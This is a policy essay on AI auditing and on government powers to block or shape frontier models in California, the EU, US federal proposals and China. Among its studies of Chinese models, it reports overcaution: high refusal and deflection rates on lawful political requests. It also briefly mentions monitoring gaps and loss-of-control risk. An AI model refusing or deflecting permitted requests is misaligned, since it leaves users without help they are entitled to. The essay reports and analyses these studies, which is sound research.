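Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to work out how auditors can apply for designation as "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly says that no one has to engage one of these organisations to develop or operate a model. The office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also called the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

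A developer might still want the audit as evidence, because an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant if someone sues over harm from a model, though it does not settle the case. Developers could also hire a California-approved organisation for their Illinois audits, which would give the voluntary scheme some practical use.

AB 1405 is stricter. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the text bars auditors with any financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois rule on financial interests, and an auditor that helps sell a developer's products would struggle to meet it. Auditors also may not check their own work. A person who had material responsibility for a system at the audited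 company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

The 12-month rule would affect this small field because evaluators often hire from the developers. The restriction seems justified, since it applies only to the individual's old area of work. For example, someone who ran OpenAI's monitoring system could audit its biological safeguards the day after leaving.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must set out the results, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor was given. The last requirement would have made the Hugging Face investigators put in writing what they volunteered about their missing records. The report goes to the audited company, which AB 1405 does not require to publish it or pass it to the state. The penalties fall on auditors, who can lose their registration for breaking the rules, while a developer can ignore a damning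 report without violating AB 1405.

SB 813 and AB 1405 both define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The definition is not limited to catastrophic risk, so it expands whenever California regulates something new about AI. For example, a 2025 state law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and an auditor checking compliance would have to study how the chatbot talks to people. If California regulated political answers from AI, audits of those would be covered too. Nothing in either law would prevent such regulation, though the First Amendment's protection of free speech would be a serious obstacle.

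The 2025 draft of SB 813, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), came closer to covering speech than the current bill does. It would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Applicants would have had to explain how they would reduce several risks, including "malign persuasion", cyberattacks and weapons. In court, judges would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The certifying body could also have withdrawn its certificate.

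Certification under that draft would have been voluntary, but a private body could have told a developer that its model was too persuasive and that the developer would lose its legal protection unless it made changes. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators later replaced this plan with a state commission that would write minimum and advanced standards for auditors. They then dropped the commission too. The final law contains neither the certificates nor the reference to persuasion.

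### The EU: a regulator that can evaluate models itself

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows a government to do much more than the American texts do. It has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such risk.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

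A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Unlike METR at Anthropic and OpenAI, an inspector working for the Commission therefore has a client that can make the company act on her findings.

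The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided they stem from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The preamble includes harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among its examples. It does not create duties, but officials and courts use it to interpret the rest of the law. An evaluation of how a model affects elections would be easier to justify under this text than under the Illinois one.

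The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is developers' main guide to what the Act means in practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so another way.

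The safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. Signatories give the AI Office any available evaluation reports, on terms that leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings, subject to confidentiality.

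A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are so few. If the qualified ones were all too busy, a company could release its model without an outside test and still comply with the Code.

### Harmful manipulation

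The Code requires signatories to examine four risks in every case. Three resemble those in the Accord and the Illinois law: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, and help with cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means using a model to strategically distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make very important decisions, for example through deception or personally targeted persuasion.

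An evaluator can study part of this, how persuasive a model is, without taking sides in politics. Suppose she recruits 2,000 people and asks them how much they support a new tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half then discuss the tax with a model instructed to argue for it, while the rest discuss something unrelated with the model. If average support rises from 50 to 58 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the second, the model raised support by 7 points. She can repeat the experiment with the model instructed to argue against the tax.

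Harm is harder to measure. People change their minds in response to good arguments, so a large shift in opinion is not by itself evidence of manipulation. The evaluator could check how the model persuaded people, including whether it invented statistics or exploited what it knew about a person's fears. To do that, she has to decide which claims were false or misleading. An invented statistic is easy to identify, but a claim that the tax "will destroy small businesses" is a prediction, and two honest evaluators might disagree about whether it deceives anyone.

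Here, a mandate to look for dangerous capabilities comes closest to a mandate to judge speech. The Code's definition partly guards against judging speech, because a model that gives one user a one-sided answer about a tax is not strategically distorting beliefs on a large scale. An evaluator who stayed within the definition would mostly study campaigns that involve thousands of conversations, tailored messages and concealed purposes.

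A company could respond to a bad evaluation result by detecting and blocking accounts that run covert influence campaigns, which would leave ordinary political conversation alone. It could also train the model to avoid persuasive political arguments, which would give every user blander answers. The Code's evaluators cannot make this choice for the company. The Commission could press for changes if it judged the risk serious enough, but the company could challenge its decision in the EU's courts, where freedom of expression is a protected right.

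### Punishing false claims after publication

Lawmakers can deal with a company that lies about safety without giving an inspector a veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Illinois adopted the same prohibition. Both states exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

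These rules apply to what a company has already said. Harrow, the invented developer, did not need permission to claim that it monitored 99 per cent of its agents' activity when the true figure was 91. If an Illinois auditor found the error, her report would go to Harrow, and a redacted copy would go to the public and the attorney general, who would then have to show that the figure mattered and was misleading. Harrow could reply that its staff had honestly overlooked one group of computers, and it might win if they had taken reasonable care. Even if it lost, the state would have punished only that statement, and Harrow could publish its next report without approval.

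The good-faith exemption makes borderline cases difficult to prosecute. In August, for example, Anthropic said in a report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, and METR thought the report understated the acceleration. The statement matched Anthropic's private estimate, and a court would probably find it reasonable, if it treated the statement as a claim about catastrophic risk at all. METR's review was a better response than a lawsuit would have been, because it put the figure in context and let readers judge.

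A ban on false statements also gives companies a reason to be vague. For a developer, describing its monitoring as "extensive" is much safer than publishing an exact figure that could be wrong. California and Illinois reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish certain information, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, although these summaries can still lack detail.

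The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a wider power. Federal law bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The agency has already used this power against AI companies. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector 53 per cent accurate on general text. The resulting order stopped Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence, but the company could keep selling the detector.

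The FTC's focus on consumers limits what it can do about risk reports. Few people choose a chatbot because of a risk report's chapter on automated research, so the agency might struggle to show that an error there affected anyone's choices. The prohibitions in California and Illinois don't have this limit, because they cover statements about catastrophic risk whether or not a customer relied on them.

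The FTC could examine political answers in a way the Illinois audit cannot. If Harrow advertised its model as politically neutral, the FTC could ask for evidence. Its investigators might ask the model matching questions about the two main parties' candidates and compare how often it criticised each candidate or refused to answer. They would judge the answers only against Harrow's own advertisement, so Harrow could end the dispute by withdrawing the word "neutral", without changing the model's answers. But if the FTC wanted different answers, it could make the investigation long and expensive, and Harrow might decide that retraining the model was cheaper than fighting.

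## The power to block a release and the fear of content control

An auditor under the Illinois law can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop the company from releasing it. In the EU, the Commission can already have a model withdrawn from the market. Several American proposals of 2026 would create a similar power to block releases, and critics fear that whoever holds it will end up deciding what models may say.

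Deciding whether to stop a model is harder than reporting on it. When METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, it could also tell readers how unsure it was. If a law had required training to stop at a doubling, an official would have had to decide whether the pace had doubled, and a mistake would have either halted a safe project or let a dangerous one continue. A veto also gives an official bargaining power. Each day of delay costs the developer money, so she may obtain changes that she has no right to demand.

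Supporters accept these drawbacks because a report may change nothing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi pointed out that the major developers already test their models before release and questioned whether the tests or audits have any "teeth". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary promises would put the public at risk.

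### Who would hold the veto

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but did not specify them.

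Anthropic later circulated a draft bill with a much narrower veto. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In his November essay, Amodei again asked for broader powers. According to InfoCom, he wanted the government to be able to block training as well as deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

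Two House bills from July would each give the power to a cabinet secretary. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the technical means to slow down or shut off their models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order.

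CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a power to block unsafe models, but had not settled how far it would go. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, campaigned for a cabinet-level AI safety agency that could inspect companies, block releases and order a pause or shutdown. An article on Freedom Bunker, which republishes news and commentary, describes his plan.

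| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | What the order could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | The government, after third-party testing | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Release, including models already released |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Development, release or internal use |
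| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, with similar figures | Development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Models in operation |
| Senate talks | The government, with a right to challenge it in federal court | The model is "unsafe"; details unsettled | Release |
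| El-Sayed's agency | The agency | Not stated in his summary of its powers | Release, development and operation |

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* gives the figures for the Kill Switch Act. They are lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but under the Kill Switch Act Homeland Security could act only after an incident. The other proposals would let an official act on a forecast of harm, which could save lives but leaves more to the official's judgement.

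None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described American AI legislation as largely stalled. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and saw a chance of a December floor vote. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

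Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and they would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. They could try to attach AI rules to routine bills that Congress has to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Some of the resistance comes from people who want stricter rules. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would rather ban "superintelligent" AI altogether.

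### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already taken frontier models offline without any of these laws. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay to June 11. The next day, the office of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. According to Freedom Bunker, the company said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics.

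Commerce used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. This is normal in export law, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineering firm can comply by keeping certain employees away from certain files, but a chatbot company with millions of users and no record of their citizenship can't screen them at 90 minutes' notice, so the directive in effect blocked all users.

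Export law also offers a company little protection. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual requirements for notice and court review. Congress wrote the act with foreign adversaries in mind, and it contains no test for whether an AI model is safe enough for the American public.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, made the administration's case on social media the next day, writing that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required such approval. In his statement, Lutnick did not name a test that the model had failed and then passed, so another developer could not have learned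 from it how to avoid the same treatment.

Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. In August, five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without explanation, and asked for a framework in law.

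The senators also wrote that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. This kind of intervention is even harder to examine than the one at Anthropic. An order has a date and an author, and a company can sue over it, but after a private discussion outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company gave in to pressure or changed its mind.

The FRONTIER Act would have required a better procedure, in which the Secretary of Commerce had to describe the danger, state the basis for the order and set conditions for lifting it. Anthropic would have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

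The first order under the act would be provisional and would lapse within 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. After a final order, the developer could go to court.

Courts could not review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds. A 19-day suspension could therefore begin and end without a judge assessing whether the evidence was sufficient. Anthropic's draft bill requires the government to persuade a judge before a suspension, which gives the developer much more protection but would be slower in an emergency.

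The FRONTIER Act might not have applied to the Fable 5 order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Act would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited another national security reason could still use export controls. Anthropic's draft tries to bar every other department and officer from suspending a model, which looks like a response to its experience in June. Even under that wording, Commerce could argue that cutting off foreigners restricts exports and does not suspend the model.

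### Sacks's argument that approval leads to censorship

Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser earlier in the year but still helped lead the President's council on science and technology. In an episode of the *All-In* podcast released on 7 November, four days after the midterm elections, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI whose concerns developers would have to satisfy before releasing a frontier model. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence", as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

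His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A department that approves models needs criteria for approving them.
2. Officials will set those criteria.
3. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials pressed social media companies to remove what they considered misinformation.
4. Officials will therefore use the approval of models to suppress views they dislike.

Sacks had given a similar warning in June about Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," he wrote, according to LatestLY's *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'*. The argument applies more directly to public ownership, because an owner can tell a company what to build. A regulator can only refuse a model or attach conditions, so the danger depends heavily on which grounds for refusal the law allows.

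### Who sets the criteria, and how wide they are

Sacks is right that approval needs criteria, but a government can have a veto without making every developer wait for approval. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, has finished a model that will earn it $10 million a day. Under an approval scheme, an official can delay the release by asking more questions. If she mentions that the model's answers about the election seem unbalanced, Harrow may decide retraining the model is cheaper than waiting another month. Harrow would have no order to appeal, because the official only made a comment.

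Under the FRONTIER Act, Harrow could release the model without asking the government. To stop the release, the Secretary of Commerce would have to issue an order describing an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still hint at such an order to pressure Harrow, but the threat would be much less convincing if she could not describe such a risk.

El-Sayed's proposed agency, which could block releases, is the proposal closest to the department Sacks described. El-Sayed's short summary lists the agency's powers but doesn't limit the grounds for using them. Amodei's June proposal also involves testing before release, but he limited the veto to his four risks.

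The FRONTIER Act would limit officials' discretion over the criteria, since Congress would write the most important one into the statute. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is very close to the one in Illinois. Sacks's own example, misinformation about COVID-19, shows how it would apply. Suppose a model tells people that a vaccine is dangerous, many believe it, and more than 50 of them die. That would be enough deaths, but the death toll alone would not meet the definition.

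The deaths would also have to come from a single incident involving a weapon, an autonomous attack or crime, or a loss of control, and a false answer about a vaccine involves none of these. As in Illinois, publicly available information does not count, which would also rule out most claims about vaccines. The law would therefore not allow an official to block the model over this answer.

One part of the act is more open to Sacks's objection. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, who would judge whether each model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The act defines the risk but not the benefits, so a verifier who thought a model spread harmful political ideas might count its benefits as small. An official at Commerce would decide which verifiers kept their licences, so verifiers would have reason to pay attention to the official's views.

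Verifiers still couldn't block a model themselves. They would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours, and an emergency order would have to meet the narrower definition. But a developer might change a model's answers just to satisfy its verifier, so the comparison of benefits and risks needs tighter wording.

Narrow criteria can miss serious faults. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent" (Fathom, 2026). A broken monitoring system like the one METR and Redwood found at OpenAI might never count as an imminent catastrophe, even though it could let one develop unnoticed. Letting officials order repairs earlier would catch more of these faults, but it would also give them more occasions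 to make demands of developers.

### What the Supreme Court left open in Murthy v. Missouri

There is good evidence that officials pressed social media companies over misinformation. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, called the Biden administration's pressure over content "unacceptable and wrong" in a September 2025 letter to the committee's chairman. The company also offered a way to return to people YouTube had banned for what they said about COVID-19 and elections.

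It is less clear whether the pressure broke the law. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal officials, arguing that the officials had violated the First Amendment by making platforms remove lawful posts. In 2023 a district judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed his order but agreed that several parts of the government had probably violated the First Amendment.

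In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that the states and users lacked standing (the right to bring the case) because they hadn't shown that the officials they sued were likely to harm them again. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started restricting some of this material before the officials contacted them. The most intense pressure had also eased by 2022, so an order against future pressure might not have helped.

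The majority did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, so it left open where persuasion became coercion in those conversations. The three dissenting justices thought that one of the users could sue and would probably win. Sacks can reasonably cite the history of the case as evidence that officials pressed companies to take down lawful speech, but not as a ruling that the pressure was unconstitutional.

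The ruling matters for AI because it makes informal pressure difficult to challenge. If the government blocked Harrow's model, Harrow could easily show that the order had harmed it. But suppose an official privately persuaded Harrow to change its model's answers about immigration. A user who sued would have to show that the official caused the change, that the change harmed him, and that a court order would help. Harrow adjusts its models all the time for its own reasons, so the user would probably struggle even more than the social media users did.

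Harrow would know about the pressure, but it might keep quiet if it needed the same official's approval for its next model. This is the strongest version of Sacks's argument. It holds even if officials write no censorship into law, as long as a company depends on their goodwill and the public can't see their conversations.

### Conditions on output without a veto

Officials can also influence what models say without the power to block a release. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be factually accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to favour "ideological dogmas"; the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion.

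The order uses contracts to enforce these principles. If a supplier still does not comply after a reasonable time to fix the problem, and the agency ends the contract for that reason, the supplier must pay to remove the model. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. It lets suppliers show that they comply by disclosing their system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or similar documents, and it permits ideological judgements that a user asks for.

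These limits matter because a government has more freedom to specify a product it buys than to regulate products sold to others. Harrow could refuse the contract and keep selling its model to the public. Or it could accept the contract, decide that maintaining two versions was too expensive, and sell the government's version to everyone. Ordinary users would then get answers shaped by a federal contract they had never seen.

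Sacks was Trump's AI adviser when the order came out. In December 2025 he accused Democratic states of trying to put "woke ideology" into models, and said Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination raised serious First Amendment concerns. The order supports his general claim that officials want to influence what models say, but a Republican administration issued it. It also shows that rejecting a release veto would not be enough to protect lawful speech.

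Although he defended the Fable 5 suspension at the time, it also supports part of his argument. The company had to satisfy officials who had not published their criteria before it could offer its model again. There is no public evidence that Commerce raised the model's political answers, but outsiders can't easily check without a published standard.

Sacks's premises therefore show only that censorship could happen, though he claims that it will. The risk would be high if the criteria were vague, negotiations were private and there was no quick route to a judge, but much lower if the law listed a few physical dangers and made officials prove their case. Such a law could even be an improvement, since the government has already stopped a model without one.

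### Liability and the approval queue

Sacks would rather leave safety to the companies and the courts. In September he told Amodei and Altman to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers punish companies for models that behave unpredictably. He also accused the two men of wanting an approval process that would replace liability.

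Amodei explicitly rejects that trade in his November essay. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every regulation. He also argues that liability cannot ensure safety by itself. A court can make a company pay after an attack, but it cannot undo the deaths, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Liability does have one advantage for speech, which is that nobody needs an official's permission before releasing a model.

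Sacks's other objection is about delay. In August he called Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected models to wait for their tests while China caught up, and said that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration take years to approve new products, according to another article on Freedom Bunker. Amodei gives this some support in his June essay, where he complains that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process and asks regulators to prepare for faster approvals.

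AI tests are much shorter than drug trials, but a queue could still form. Suppose one government team needs 20 working days per model and works 240 days a year, so it can test 12 models a year. If developers submit 18 a year, six will be left over after the first year and 12 after the second. A new model will then have to wait a year for its turn. A second team would raise capacity to 24 and prevent the backlog, although models that arrived together would still wait a few weeks.

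Amodei's proposal would allow authorised private organisations to do the testing, which could add capacity faster than a government agency could by hiring. But competing testers might attract business by being quick and lenient, and there are currently few of them. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would not create a queue because neither makes a developer wait for government approval before release.

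Sacks also believes that Anthropic wants rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Anthropic disputes this and points to exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up would not have to hire one. But a start-up that trained a large enough model could still receive an emergency order, and losing its only product for 45 days would hurt it far more than a 45-day order would hurt Google.

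## Inspection that covers speech: China's model assessments and the EU's platform audits

David Sacks predicts that a government with the power to approve AI models will end up controlling what they say. In China, a company already has to test its model's political answers and file a report with the government before offering the model to the public. The EU's inspection regime also covers speech, but it applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. Outside auditors check each year how these companies handle risks, including harm to public debate.

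### What a chatbot needs before launch in China

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Before launching a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. That wording could cover almost any public chatbot. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that the rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration by November 2025.

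A technical standard sets out how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the first version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is translated into English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" means the standard is only recommended, but a company that needs the regulator's acceptance has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

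The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions that could draw out bad answers, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining social stability, promoting terrorism or pornography | 400 |
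| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can spread the remaining 870 questions as it likes. Much of the list covers harms that American developers also try to prevent, such as defaming people or giving out private information. The first group differs because it treats some criticism that is lawful in other countries as a safety fault, and "harming the national image" could describe an accurate account of a famine.

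None of the 31 risks concerns a model that escapes its developer's control. The 2024 version told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. A company could therefore meet every numerical threshold without testing for rogue behaviour.

### How a model is scored

Besides the main set of questions, the company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass just by training its model to avoid politics.

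Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot called Lantern. Its staff draw random samples from the question sets and get these results:

| Test | Sample | Lantern's result | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | 940 (94%) | At least 90% |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 | 921 (92.1%) | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | 288 (96%) | At least 95% |
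| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | 24 (8%) | At most 5% |

Lantern fails because it refuses too many questions. It may refuse at most 15 in the last sample, so the engineers must get it to answer at least nine more.

One of the 24 refused questions might be about how China chooses its president. If the engineers only stop Lantern from refusing, it might describe the process in a way that counts as harming the national image and loses marks in the main test, so they have to train it to give an acceptable answer. This is content control, because failing the assessment can keep the model off the market until its answers on a lawful subject change.

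The 90 per cent mark is less strict than it seems. If 200 of the 1,000 questions in a sample concern "socialist core values", Lantern could answer half of them badly and still pass, provided all its other answers were acceptable. The separate refusal test would catch some of these failures. But the company also writes the questions and could make them easy, so the strictness of the assessment depends largely on whether the regulator does its own checks.

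### Who tests and who sees the result

Under the 2024 version, the company could test its own model or hire an outside assessor. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part all had to sign an in-house report. The company then submitted the report as part of its filing. The document does not require publication of the results, so users would not necessarily learn which questions a model had to refuse.

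The regulator also checks models itself. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which says that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign between April and July 2025, the CAC reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. The CAC can fine a company or shut it down, so its inspectors have far more influence over a developer than METR has over Anthropic.

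### The effect on political answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

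Chinese training data probably explains part of the gap, since decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet. If data were the whole explanation, Chinese models should have behaved much more like foreign ones when asked in English, but the language of the question made less difference than whether the model was Chinese or foreign. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese models were not simply less capable.

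Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused much less often than the later Chinese models. This before-and-after comparison is weak because ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

In a September 2026 preprint, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues made a tighter comparison. They asked models to help with lawful, non-violent political activities and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused when asked in English.

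| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, but 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for it. They refused 41.7 per cent of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. Three of the four could nearly always recognise, when asked, that such criticism did not involve organising, so those three were not refusing because they mistook it for organising.

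The 5 per cent limit on refusals evidently does not prevent this. It applies only to a set of questions that the company writes, which need not include a request to draft a complaint about a mayor. A model can also avoid helping without refusing, and an inspector who counted only refusals would miss this. About 23 per cent of the Chinese models' political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English.

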